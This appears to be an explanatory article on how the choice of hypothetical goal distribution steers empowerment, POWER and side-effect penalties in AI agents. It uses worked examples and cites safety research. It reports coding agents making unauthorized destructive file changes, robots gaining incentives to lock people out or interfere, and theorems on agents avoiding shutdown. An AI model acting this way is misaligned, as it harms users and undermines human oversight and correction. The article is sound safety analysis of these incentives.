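# How the choice of hypothetical goal distribution steers option-preserving AI behavior

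## Why keeping options open requires a list of goals

In artificial intelligence, option-preserving behavior means acting so that many different goals stay within reach. Researchers have studied it both to keep robots from damaging things their instructions don't cover and to explain why agents with very different goals might all try to gain control. Some designs raise an agent's empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how much its actions can affect what happens next. Some compute POWER, an agent's average ability to achieve goals in a stated range. Others add an impact penalty for changes in how well the agent could pursue goals other than its own.

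All of these designs depend on a goal distribution, which is a set of hypothetical goals with a weight on each, even if the designer never wrote one down. Two designers who run the same algorithm on the same robot can get opposite behavior if their goal distributions differ. Readers can calculate this difference by hand once they know a few terms from reinforcement learning.

### States, rewards and optimal value

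In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes the field's standard model, the Markov decision process, as a repeated loop. The agent observes the current state, a description of its surroundings, and takes an action. The environment then moves to the next state according to transition probabilities, and the agent receives a reward. A reward function represents a goal formally by assigning a number to each state. The simplest kind, a state-indicator goal, gives reward 1 in one state and 0 in all others.

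Reward that arrives later usually counts for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward of 1 that arrives after k steps counts as γ to the power k. At γ = 0.9, that reward counts as about 0.59 after five steps. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) interprets γ as the chance that the task continues for another step.

The optimal value of a state, for a given reward function, is the highest discounted reward an agent could expect to collect from there by pursuing that reward function perfectly. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it as the expected return from the best available action. For a state-indicator goal that ends on arrival, optimal value works like a measure of closeness. It is 1 at the goal, 0.59 if the agent is certain to reach the goal in five steps, and 0 if no route leads there. An irreversible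 action can reduce a positive value to 0 by removing every route to the goal.

### What a task reward leaves out

Suppose a designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses this example to explain the problem of side effects. The reward depends only on the box, so the robot will probably knock over the vase if that is even slightly quicker than going around it. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot might still short out a socket or damage a wall, and it may not be feasible to list every disruption in advance.

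A side effect here is a change the agent causes that its task did not require and that makes other goals harder to achieve. One cause is a badly chosen reward. Another is a gap in the agent's model of the world, which can cause side effects even when its goal is fine. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) addresses this second cause. Option-preserving designs help little with it, because an agent can't avoid a loss of options it doesn't foresee.

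Leike and colleagues turned the problem into a small test on a grid. An agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 for every step, and a box blocks the way. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, and the agent can never get it out. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right, where the agent can still move it back. A second scoring rule, hidden from the agent, subtracts 10 points if the box ends up in a corner. They tried two standard learning algorithms on this and related tests. Both learned to collect the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden score, as expected, because neither had a mechanism for handling what the visible reward left out.

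Much more capable agents have the same trouble with real files. In one task from *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the user wants a script that appends one file to another without appending the same text again on a second run. The agent prevented the repetition by emptying the source file, which nobody had asked it to change. Across 150 such tasks, frontier coding agents did the job correctly 95% of the time on average, but they did it without causing the harm in question only 37% of the time. These figures don't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which a weaker model had already done damage. The 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) also contain deliberate traps, such as two messages with the same subject line. Eleven models made changes the user had not authorized in 15.2%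 of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Excluding ambiguous requests lowers the second figure to 4.1%.

Both benchmarks detect harm with checks specific to each task. These checks work for grading, but a designer who relied on them would again have to list every vase the agent must not break. An agent that has to avoid side effects in unfamiliar places needs a general rule, and the obvious candidate is a penalty on change. Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing the distance between the present state and the starting state, but noted that such an agent would resist every change, including those caused by other people or the ordinary course of events. The distance also depends on how the designer describes a state, so a spinning fan could count as either constant or always changing.

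Krakovna and colleagues start from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do other things in the same place. An agent that breaks a vase, for example, can't later put flowers in it. Their method therefore scores a state by how well the agent could perform possible future tasks, and a side effect is whatever lowers that score. They describe this as replacing the complex problem of defining side effects with the simpler problem of defining future tasks. The second problem probably is simpler, but somebody still has to choose the tasks.

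### The common formula

The option value of a state s is

O(s) = Σ p(g) × V(g, s), summed over all goals g,

where p(g) is the weight on goal g and V(g, s) is the optimal value of s for that goal. Krakovna and colleagues add a multiple of this sum to the agent's reward, with equal weight on every possible goal state. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, call the same quantity average optimal value and build a formal theory of power on it; for a continuous range of goals, an average takes the place of the sum. The order of operations matters. The formula finds the best plan for each goal separately and only then averages, so it credits the agent with knowing the goal by the time it acts.

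Choosing which goals to include is one of four decisions that go into the formula. A goal left off the list has weight zero, so the agent faces no penalty for making it unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues show that a list with only one goal, "return to the starting state", reproduces an older rule that rewards reversibility. That rule fails when the task itself is irreversible. Once a cook has broken an egg for an omelette, the one goal on the list is unreachable, and setting fire to the kitchen adds no further penalty.

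The designer also has to decide how much weight each goal gets and how to scale its reward function, meaning how large to make the numbers. The scale determines how much full success at one goal counts relative to full success at another. V also depends on the abilities of the person or machine whose optimal value it measures. In the formulas above, that is the agent. Amodei and colleagues noted that avoiding side effects is only a proxy for not harming the interests of others. An agent can preserve its own options and still take away someone else's. For example, if a robot puts a crate on a high shelf, the robot can still reach it but a short person cannot.

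### One room, five outcomes

A robot renovating a room could leave it in one of two conditions. Condition A keeps the carpet, and the room can later become a bedroom, a study or a nursery. Condition B exposes the concrete, and the room can become a workshop or a gym. Neither condition allows the other's outcomes. We ignore discounting and assume that someone converts the room once and collects the reward of the final outcome.

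| Goal distribution, and whose ability | Option value of A | Option value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on five state-indicator goals | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Independent random rewards, uniform between 0 and 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Study and nursery left off the list, equal weight on the other three | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 70% of the weight on workshop and gym | 3/10 | 7/10 |
| Equal weights, reward for the workshop tripled | 3/5 | 4/5 |
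| Equal weights, for an owner unable to produce a study or nursery | 1/5 | 2/5 |

In the top row, each goal rewards exactly one outcome, and condition A gives access to three of the five outcomes. With independent random rewards, every outcome instead gets its own random number between 0 and 1, and the agent takes the best one it can reach. The chance that n such numbers all fall below x is xⁿ, so the expected value of the largest is the integral of 1 − xⁿ from 0 to 1, which is n/(n + 1). Access to one outcome is therefore worth 1/2 on average, access to two is worth 2/3, and access to three is worth 3/4.

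Condition A scores higher in both rows, but by very different margins, and the margin matters when keeping options open competes with the task. Suppose preserving the carpet reduces the robot's task reward by 0.1. With equal weight on five state-indicator goals, A's advantage is 0.2, so the robot preserves the carpet. With random rewards, the advantage is 1/12, or about 0.08, so the robot pulls it up. The gap between the two goal distributions widens in larger environments. Under equally weighted state-indicator goals, the 100th reachable outcome adds as much as the second did, while under independent random rewards it adds about 0.0001.

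The remaining rows all put B ahead, and each alters just one of the four decisions. The room is the same throughout.

The formula doesn't distinguish between how much a goal matters and how likely anyone is to want it, because it multiplies p(g) by V(g, s) and only the product affects the result. For example, a weight of 3/7 on the workshop and 1/7 on each other goal, with every reward set to 7/5, gives 3/5 for A and 4/5 for B, the same as tripling the workshop's reward.

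Economists encountered this problem long ago. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later, and who prefer larger menus because they are unsure what they will want. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, illustrates the problem with a retailer who signs a supply contract before learning whether demand will be high or low. Changing the retailer's probabilities and rescaling the profits in each case to compensate leaves the ranking of menus unchanged, so an observer who sees only that ranking cannot separate how likely each level of demand is from how important it is to the retailer. Ahn and Sarver (2013) proved that the two can be separated if the observer also sees the later choices from the menu.

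"Equal weights" is therefore an incomplete description until the agent's designer also fixes the scale of each goal. Multiplying a reward function by ten doesn't change the best way of pursuing it, but it multiplies that goal's contribution to the sum by ten. Some impact penalties divide the sum by its total size, which removes a factor common to all the goals but doesn't correct for one goal being ten times larger than the others.

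### A belief about the goal, or a device for protecting options

The right row of the table depends partly on what the goal distribution is for. If it represents a belief, p(g) should be the probability that people turn out to want g, and the scale of g should reflect how much they would gain.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, worked out this version. Their agent begins with a distribution over possible goals, and at some later time a person reveals the true one. An empty restaurant is in much the same position before the first customer orders. Turner and colleagues proved that the best policy in the meantime trades off the reward the agent can expect now, averaged over the possible goals, against its average ability to pursue those goals when the news arrives. If the agent has a fixed chance q of learning the goal at each step,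 it should treat the reward of each state as

(1 − q) × average reward + q × average optimal value,

with the discount factor reduced to (1 − q)γ.

As q shrinks toward zero, the second term vanishes, and so does any reason to keep options open. In the renovated room, for example, if the five state-indicator goals have equal weights, an owner who has to pick an outcome without knowing the goal has a 1/5 chance of picking the right one in either condition A or condition B. The extra outcome in A helps only an owner who learns the goal before choosing.

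Some convenient distributions are rather odd if taken as beliefs. Under independent random rewards, a room with a smashed vase is as likely to suit its owner as the same room with the vase intact. Amodei and colleagues had instead proposed an agent that is uncertain about its reward function and has a prior under which random changes are more likely to be bad than good. They reasoned that the environment is already pretty good by human standards.

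The alternative is to judge the goal distribution only by whether it produces good behavior. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) has the agent protect its ability to pursue randomly drawn reward functions, without assuming that the true goal is among them. This approach assumes that the optimal values for different goals rise and fall together. Spilled paint or a broken machine interferes with many goals, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue arbitrary ones will often also protect its ability to pursue the right one. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) found that a single random reward function was enough to avoid many side effects in environments larger than toy grids.

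The bet looks good for broken machines but much worse for carpet and concrete, where every action the robot takes helps some goals and hurts others, so the result depends on how the goals are weighted. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli acknowledge that the distribution over true goals is hard to specify in practice. They see existing methods as "reasonably insensitive" to it and call for more theory. Results from the room example are mixed. A stays ahead when equally weighted state-indicator goals are replaced with independent random rewards, but not when 70% of the weight moves to the workshop and gym.

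## Empowerment and the goals it takes for granted

A designer needs a list of goals to compute the option value of a room, but empowerment seems to make the list unnecessary. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv sought a measure of which situations any organism or robot should prefer, whatever its body or task. They noticed that high-status chimpanzees, people with money and Othello players with many legal moves could all do many different things if they wanted to. In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani make the same point with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. They call empowerment task-independent because computing it requires no specified goal or reward.

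Empowerment still ranks situations, and that ranking favors some goals over others. In simple worlds, it is exactly the ranking that equally weighted state-indicator goals would give.

### Control measured in bits

The definition comes from the mathematics of communication. The agent's action plays the part of a message, and the state of the world some time later is the signal that arrives at the other end. Imagine an observer who sees only that later state and tries to work out what the agent did. The mutual information between action and state is the average amount the observer learns, in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers:

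I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) × p(s′|a) × log₂[p(s′|a) / p(s′)], summed over all actions a and later states s′.

Here p(a) is the chance that the agent takes action a, p(s′|a) is the chance that this action leads to s′, and p(s′) is the overall chance of s′. Empowerment is the channel capacity, which is the highest value of I over all choices of p(a). Klyubin and colleagues use sequences of n actions instead of single actions, and their "state" is whatever the agent's sensor shows after n steps. An agent with a hundred actions whose results all look the same to its sensor has zero empowerment.

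Because of the maximization, empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it actually does. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) compare computing empowerment to removing the agent's controller and studying the body that remains.

In the renovated room, condition A allows a bedroom, a study or a nursery. If the robot picks each conversion a third of the time, an observer can identify its choice from the finished room and gains log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. No other mix of choices gives more information, so this is condition A's empowerment. Condition B allows a workshop or a gym, so its empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

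Now suppose the nursery job in condition A goes wrong half the time, and the room then ends up as a bedroom or a study with equal chance. Let n be the probability that the room ends up as a nursery, so the robot attempts one with probability 2n. The observer's uncertainty about the finished room is h(n) + 1 − n bits, where h(n) is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no event of probability n. Knowing the action would leave 1.5 bits of uncertainty after each nursery attempt and none otherwise, or 3n on average. The mutual information is the difference,

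1 + h(n) − 4n,

which peaks at n = 1/17. The best mix attempts the nursery only 12% of the time, against 44% each for the bedroom and the study, and empowerment falls to log₂(17/8), about 1.09 bits. Losing the nursery altogether would cost the robot only another 0.09 bits.

Empowerment favors actions whose results an observer can tell apart, whether those results are successes or failures, so it only roughly favors goals the agent can achieve reliably. Suppose a failed nursery job leaves a wrecked room that no other action produces. The nursery job still succeeds only half the time, but empowerment returns to 1.58 bits, because an observer who finds the wreck knows what the robot was attempting.

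### The implied goal distribution

When actions have deterministic results, empowerment is log₂ N, where N is the number of distinct states the agent can reach within n steps. With equal weights on state-indicator goals and no discounting, the option value is N divided by a constant, so both measures increase with N. An agent that chooses the most empowered of several situations therefore acts as if people were equally likely to want any distinguishable state within n steps and would never want anything beyond that.

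Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment on an endless grid, where an agent can step in four directions or stay put. The agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, so five steps give it 61 reachable cells and 5.93 bits of empowerment. In their 100-cell maze, with ten steps allowed, empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and tended to be higher in cells with a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze. These differences depend heavily on n. With enough steps, the agent could reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so empowerment would be 6.64 bits throughout and the agent would have no reason to prefer one cell to another.

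The logarithm affects how much the agent will give up for more reachable outcomes, but not how it ranks choices whose results are certain. A second reachable outcome adds a full bit, while the hundredth adds about 0.014. The logarithm also makes the agent cautious about gambles. Suppose it must choose between a room with three possible uses and a coin flip between a room with one use and a room with six. The coin flip offers more uses on average (3.5) but fewer bits (1.29, compared with 1.58), so an agent that maximizes expected empowerment takes the room with three.

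With noise, the weights are harder to interpret, because they come out of the maximization. The 12% on the nursery is nobody's estimate of how often people want nurseries. An equivalent definition, which information theorists proved decades ago, gives a better idea of what the weights are for:

max over p(a) of I(A; S′) = min over q of max over a of D(p(·|a) ‖ q).

Here q is a forecast of the final state, made without knowing which action the agent will take. D is the average number of bits by which that forecast falls short of one made knowing the action. An opponent then picks the action that makes D largest. Empowerment is that largest D when the forecast is chosen to keep it as small as possible.

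In condition A with reliable conversions, the best forecast gives each outcome a probability of 1/3, and the shortfall is 1.58 bits whatever the robot does. Any other forecast gives some outcome less than 1/3, and the opponent will choose that one. In the noisy room, the best forecast is 8/17 for the bedroom, 8/17 for the study and 1/17 for the nursery, and the shortfall is 1.09 bits for all three actions. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) shows that the shortfall must be the same for every option with positive weight, so comparing the shortfalls also checks the calculation.

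The weights therefore describe the hardest case for a forecaster. They also change from one state to the next, since the possible actions and their results differ. A designer who treats empowerment as a prior over human goals is using a prior that changes whenever the robot's abilities change.

### What the theorems about reward establish

If empowerment is meant to be a proxy for unknown goals, more empowerment should lead to more reward once the goals are known. Three results address this claim, each under its own assumptions about reward.

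Eysenbach and colleagues consider an agent that practices before anyone gives it a reward function, as skill-discovery algorithms do. The input to their channel is a policy, a complete rule for choosing actions, and the output is the states that policy visits. The agent starts from some distribution over states, an opponent picks any reward function on states, and the agent adapts. Its loss has two parts: the reward it misses compared with the best policy, and the distance D between its new distribution over states and its starting one. They prove that the worst-case loss is lowest when the starting distribution is the average distribution the agent gets by mixing policies to maximize mutual information, and that this lowest loss equals the channel's capacity.

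In the proof, the opponent first chooses a target policy and then the reward function that suits it best. For each state, that reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the target policy's visit frequency to the state's probability under the starting distribution. The proof uses only the worst-case reward, not a probability distribution over rewards.

This is good advice on how to prepare within a given environment, but it doesn't support moving to a more empowered one, because a higher capacity means a higher worst-case cost. In the renovated room that cost is 1.58 bits in condition A and 1 bit in condition B, and an agent with only one reachable outcome has nothing to regret. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the adaptation step is idealized, since the agent changes its distribution over states directly, without collecting data.

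*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) offers a theorem about average reward. It concerns a robot that tries to empower a person, and it replaces capacity with "effective empowerment", the mutual information between the person's actions and future states under the policies both of them actually follow, added up over time with discounting. The person has a reward function unknown to the robot and tends to choose better actions, with a strength β. For a discount factor γ close enough to 1, the theorem states that

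√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward,

where e is about 2.718. The average runs over reward functions that divide a fixed total among all states, with every division equally likely. For reward distributions in general, the argument needs a correction term that favors the states people are more likely to want. The theorem also assumes that the person has some chance of reaching every state from the start.

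As γ approaches 1, the proof relies on the distant future no longer depending on what the person does now. If every effect eventually fades in this way, the left side of the inequality shrinks toward zero, and the bound barely constrains reward. The inequality can fail when effects last. Suppose a person chooses between two permanent outcomes and is nearly indifferent, so β is close to 0. The choice carries about one bit of information about the future, but the right side is close to 0, since average reward can't exceed 1. Permanent outcomes are the main reason for wanting an agent to keep options open, so the theorem gives little support to using empowerment for that purpose.

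Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. They propose instead to add up a person's chances of attaining each possible goal and take the logarithm of the sum. They prove that this measure is at least as large as empowerment for a fully rational person who makes a single choice, with one goal per final outcome and no discounting. In the noisy room, the best chances are 1, 1 and 1/2, which add up to 2.5 and give 1.32 bits, compared with an empowerment of 1.09 bits. Heitzig and Potham prefer to square each chance before adding, so that goals the person can't reliably attain count for less. The bound then applies to a version of empowerment with a penalty for unpredictable results.

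The bound guarantees that a rational person with high empowerment can attain many goals, or at least has a fair chance at them, but a person who can attain many goals may not have high empowerment. Two more rooms illustrate this. In the first, the robot can make a bedroom for certain, or start a job that yields a study or a nursery with equal chance. In the second, it can make a bedroom for certain, attempt a study, or attempt a nursery, and each attempt succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves a bedroom. In both rooms, the best chance is 1 for the bedroom and 1/2 for each of the others, so every weighting of state-indicator goals scores the rooms equally. But empowerment is 1 bit in the first room and 0.58 bits in the second, so no fixed weighting of state-indicator goals reproduces empowerment once results are uncertain.

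The guarantee also disappears when people make mistakes. Suppose an owner has three buttons, one for each use of the room, but can't read the labels and presses one at random. Empowerment is still 1.58 bits, but the owner's chance of getting any particular room is 1/3, so the chances add up to 1 and the logarithm of that sum is zero.

### Encodings, swaps and interference

Since every distinguishable state counts equally, a designer can change the goal distribution by describing the world in more detail. Klyubin and colleagues put a pushable box on their grid. When the sensor showed only the agent's position, five-step empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, as if the box weren't there. When it also showed the box's position, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box. In the renovated room, suppose the robot can paint a workshop in any of four colors and its sensor registers them.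 Condition B now has five outcomes and 2.32 bits, so the added colors move it ahead of condition A. Equal weights cause this failure, and a designer could restore the original ranking by dividing one share of weight among the four colors.

Turner and colleagues complain that empowerment is too sensitive to how the designer encodes actions, though they don't give an example. The simplest change is to add a second button that does the same thing as the first, but this doesn't affect empowerment, because the maximization counts the two as one. Changing the size of an action does affect it, since an agent can get further in n actions if "walk to the wall" counts as a single action.

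Duplicate buttons also matter if something in the world records which one the agent presses. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a bystander who writes down everything the agent does gives it maximum empowerment, however little else changes. On the open grid, five actions over five steps make 3,125 sequences, so recording them raises empowerment from 5.93 bits to 11.6. This is again a result of equal weights, since a different line in a notebook counts as much as a different place to stand.

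A loss of options is harder to detect when the robot gains others in exchange. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Suppose a robot takes the sushi off and puts a vase in its place, and the vase breaks at the end of the belt. The robot has lost every future that contains an intact vase and gained futures that contain uneaten sushi. If it gained as many futures as it lost, empowerment hasn't changed, and a penalty on lost empowerment would be zero.

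Weighting vase futures three times as heavily as sushi futures would catch this swap, because the loss would outweigh the gain. But some other swap would then balance out, since any single total lets gains cancel losses. The main problem is therefore adding up the futures before comparing them. Krakovna and colleagues keep the equal weights but compare the reachability of each state separately and count only the decreases, so the loss of the vase counts regardless of what happens to the sushi.

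They also warn that maximizing empowerment would reward interference, in which the agent departs from the normal course of events for reasons unrelated to its task. An agent that can see and push a box gains empowerment by stopping a person from carrying it off. The sushi gives the same incentive. While the dish is uneaten, the robot can keep it or let the person have it later, but once the person has eaten it, the robot can no longer keep it. Without discounting, every goal is at least as attainable before the meal as after it, so no choice of weights makes the robot prefer to let the person eat. This happens because the robot gets credit for its control over the dish, even if the person would otherwise have eaten it.

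Shutdown is the extreme case. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with the agent's death, and they see a natural drive to avoid death as a consequence of maximizing empowerment. That drive may suit a model of an animal, but it gives a robot a reason to avoid being switched off.

Other people's freedom can also lower a robot's empowerment. In the noisy room, the nursery job might fail half the time because the owner steps in and finishes the room as a bedroom or a study. The robot would raise its empowerment from 1.09 bits to 1.58 by locking the owner out. Reweighting the three outcomes wouldn't remove this incentive unless the nursery got no weight, because the robot measures its own control over the room, not the owner's.

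## Averaging over an explicit goal distribution

To compute POWER, a designer first writes down a goal distribution, then calculates the agent's average ability to achieve the goals in it. The designer can therefore read the weights beforehand and adjust any that look wrong, which isn't possible with empowerment because its weights come out of the calculation. Turner and colleagues introduced POWER in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, drawing on philosophers who define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They wanted to clarify a dispute in AI safety between researchers who expect capable agents to seek power whatever their goals and others who suspect that this expectation just projects human instincts onto machines.

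### The formula

For a state s and a discount factor γ,

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where the average runs over the reward functions in the goal distribution, R(s) is the reward in state s, and V*(s) is the optimal value of s for that same reward function. Goals no longer end on arrival here. An agent that settles in a state collects its reward again at every step.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change the reward for being there. Suppose the only goal is an unconverted room with its carpet intact, and the robot has to convert the room at the next step. The optimal value is 1, but all of it comes from the reward for the current state, so POWER is 0 after the subtraction. Under independent random rewards, the subtraction never changes how states compare, since every state's own reward averages 1/2. It matters when the distribution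 favors some states over others.

The remaining rewards start one step later, so they carry a factor of γ, which the division removes. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the total into an average. A reward of 1 at every future step would add up to 9 at γ = 0.9 and to 99 at γ = 0.99, and the multiplication puts both on a common scale. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

Turner and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for every goal distribution with bounded rewards. If an agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. So a far-sighted agent that tries to maximize POWER has almost no reason to avoid a change it can quickly undo, whichever goal distribution the designer chose. The choice of distribution matters most for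 permanent changes.

### The renovated room again

If the robot converts the room one step after reaching condition A or condition B, and the result is permanent, the discount factor cancels out and POWER depends only on the goal distribution.

| Goal distribution | Condition A | Condition B | Finished gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random rewards, uniform between 0 and 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
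| Equal weight on five state-indicator goals | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| The gym is the one known goal | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In a finished gym, the robot has no choices left and its empowerment is zero. Its POWER under independent random rewards is still 1/2, because an arbitrary outcome is worth 1/2 on average. If everyone knows that the owner wants a gym, the finished gym has the highest POWER possible. Similarly, Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal is to be in the shutdown state, then shutdown has maximal POWER. Extra options raise POWER only when the goal distribution leaves doubt about which option will turn out best.

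The value of an unreliable option also depends on the distribution. One example is the nursery job that fails half the time, leaving a bedroom or a study with equal chance. Under equally weighted state-indicator goals, it adds 1/10 to the POWER of condition A, half of what a reliable nursery would add. Under independent random rewards, it adds 1/36, a third of what a reliable nursery would add, because the robot attempts the job only when the nursery's reward is well above the other two, and half of those attempts fail.

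POWER also distinguishes outcomes an agent can keep from outcomes it can only visit. Suppose the owner of a gym can turn it into a concert hall but must turn it back the next day. One of Turner and colleagues' examples has this structure, and under independent random rewards the gym's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.9 that is 0.59, compared with 0.67 if the owner could keep the concert hall.

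### Letting outcomes trade rewards

The known-goal row of the table seems to count against the claim that agents generally seek options, since a suitable distribution can rank any state highest. Turner and colleagues respond with a symmetry argument, in which they start from any distribution and examine what happens when outcomes swap rewards.

If a reward function makes condition B better than condition A, either the workshop or the gym must have a higher reward than the bedroom, the study and the nursery. Swapping the workshop's reward with the bedroom's and the gym's with the study's, while leaving the nursery's unchanged, gives the highest reward to the bedroom or the study. Only condition A offers those rooms, so A is now better. Every reward function that favors B therefore has a partner that favors A, and no two share a partner because repeating the swap restores the original. The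 argument fails in the other direction because, if the nursery has the highest reward, A is better both before and after the swap.

An orbit is the set of reward functions produced by rearranging the same numbers in every possible way. Five different numbers can be assigned to the five outcomes in 120 ways. The largest number lands on one of condition A's outcomes in 72 of them and on one of condition B's in 48. Turner and colleagues describe this comparison as a vote among the members of the orbit, in which the side with more options always gets at least as many votes as the other.

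A goal distribution also has an orbit, which we get by applying each rearrangement to all of its reward functions at once. Suppose the workshop and the gym each have 35% of the weight and the other three outcomes have 10% each. There are ten ways to place the two large weights, and Condition A has more POWER in nine of them. Condition B has more only in the original distribution.

In these theorems, "most" therefore means only that, for any bounded goal distribution, at least as many members of its orbit give A more POWER than B as give B more POWER than A. This implies nothing about any particular member. In the orbit of ten, an owner who probably wants a workshop or a gym is the exception, and the preferences of the other nine hypothetical owners don't give that owner a reason to keep the carpet. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they count every member equally, although some may be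 more likely to arise in practice, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function instead of an arbitrary one. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, questions how much such theorems can support fears about existential risk from AI.

Independent random rewards stay the same when outcomes trade places, and so do equal weights on state-indicator goals, so each of these distributions is the only member of its orbit. Within an orbit, the distributions that give condition B more POWER than A can't outnumber those that give A more, so a distribution alone in its orbit must give A at least as much POWER as B. The two distributions agree in the table because both treat all outcomes alike, and their agreement is not evidence about what people want from their rooms.

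The vote also compares only two states at a time. Most members of an orbit may rank a first state above a second, and most may rank the second above a third, without most of them agreeing on the full order, because the two majorities may not have exactly the same members. The vote also doesn't measure the margin by which each member ranks A higher, which could be tiny for every member that votes for A.

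The theorem also requires the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one that matches it in timing as well as in number, so having more outcomes isn't enough. Suppose condition A's three conversions take ten steps and condition B's two take one. With equal weights on state-indicator goals and γ = 0.9, A's POWER drops to 0.23, while B's stays at 0.4. As γ approaches 1, the delay stops mattering, and the comparison depends only on where the agent can eventually settle.

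In that limit, Turner and colleagues derive their best-known conclusion, that an agent does better by avoiding shutdown under most rearrangements of a reward function. An agent that maximizes its average reward over time has to settle somewhere, and shutdown is usually a single permanent state among many. If the agent could settle in any of 1,000 states, each with a different reward, shutdown would be the best choice in only one of every 1,000 rearrangements. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, with its scoring removed. A player who dies immediately gets one particular game-over screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other end states. Survival is therefore better under most rearrangements, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

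These results assume agents that act optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) studied a wider range of decision-makers, including optimal ones, random ones, and ones that learn from experience. They found that many are retargetable, which roughly means that changing the agent's goal can redirect its behavior.

A designer should also distinguish POWER, which averages how well the agent would do, from the vote over actions, which counts how many goals make an action best. If the reward for the workshop is tripled in the example of the owner with five equally weighted goals, condition A is still better for three of the five goals. But condition B has more POWER, at 4/5 against 3/5, because one of its outcomes now has a much larger reward. Turner and colleagues found an environment with the same mismatch, where heading for more POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

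### States, final outcomes and whole histories

The average also depends on what the goals can reward. Suppose a robot starts with a white wall and a connected paint sprayer. It can keep the sprayer connected or permanently disconnect it, which leaves the wall white. Each morning for the next ten days, it presses a white or blue button. If the sprayer is connected, the wall turns that color.

| What the goal depends on | Possibilities if connected | Possibilities if disconnected | Share of rearrangements that favor staying connected |
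|---|---|---|---|
| Final wall color and condition of the sprayer | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ten-day history of the wall and sprayer | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024/1,025 |
| That history plus every button the robot pressed | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1/2 |

The shares assume that every possibility has a different value. If goals can depend on the whole history of the wall, disconnecting the sprayer rules out nearly every possible history, so it is the worse choice under almost every rearrangement. But if the history also includes the button presses, the robot loses no options by disconnecting, because it can still produce 1,024 different sequences of presses. Under an arbitrary goal, one of those is as likely to be highly valued as any sequence of colors. Agents with such goals therefore have no general tendency to keep the sprayer, and one whose goal was chosen at random would appear to press buttons at random.

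Turner and colleagues' theorems use rewards on states, which an agent adds up over time. If a white wall has a higher reward than a blue one on Monday, it also has a higher reward on Tuesday, so of the 1,024 color sequences, only all white or all blue can be the single best one. State rewards therefore favor staying connected in 2/3 of rearrangements, the same share as goals about the final outcome.

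With a short enough horizon, averaging over rewards on states gives a different result from averaging over goals about final outcomes. As γ approaches 0, the robot in the renovated room maximizes only the reward at the next step. Conditions A and B are each a single state, so under independent random rewards, half of the goals favor A and half favor B. Condition A still has more POWER, but an agent with such a short horizon has no tendency to choose it.

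Goals can also be coarser than states. Suppose owners care only about whether a room is quiet or noisy, and each quality gets its own random reward. All three outcomes of condition A are quiet and both outcomes of condition B are noisy, so both conditions have a POWER of 1/2. Finer descriptions can instead raise POWER. If each of the four workshop colors from the empowerment example gets its own random reward, condition B's POWER rises to 5/6, above condition A's 3/4. Giving all four colors the same random reward returns B to 2/3, so the error came from treating the colors' rewards as independent.

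### POWER in mazes

Harris computed POWER in small grid environments with rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. On a three-by-three grid, the center has the most POWER and the corners have the least. For a very short-sighted agent, POWER is n/(n + 1), where n is the number of cells the agent can occupy at the next step, including its current one. That gives 3/4 in a corner, 4/5 on an edge and 5/6 in the center.

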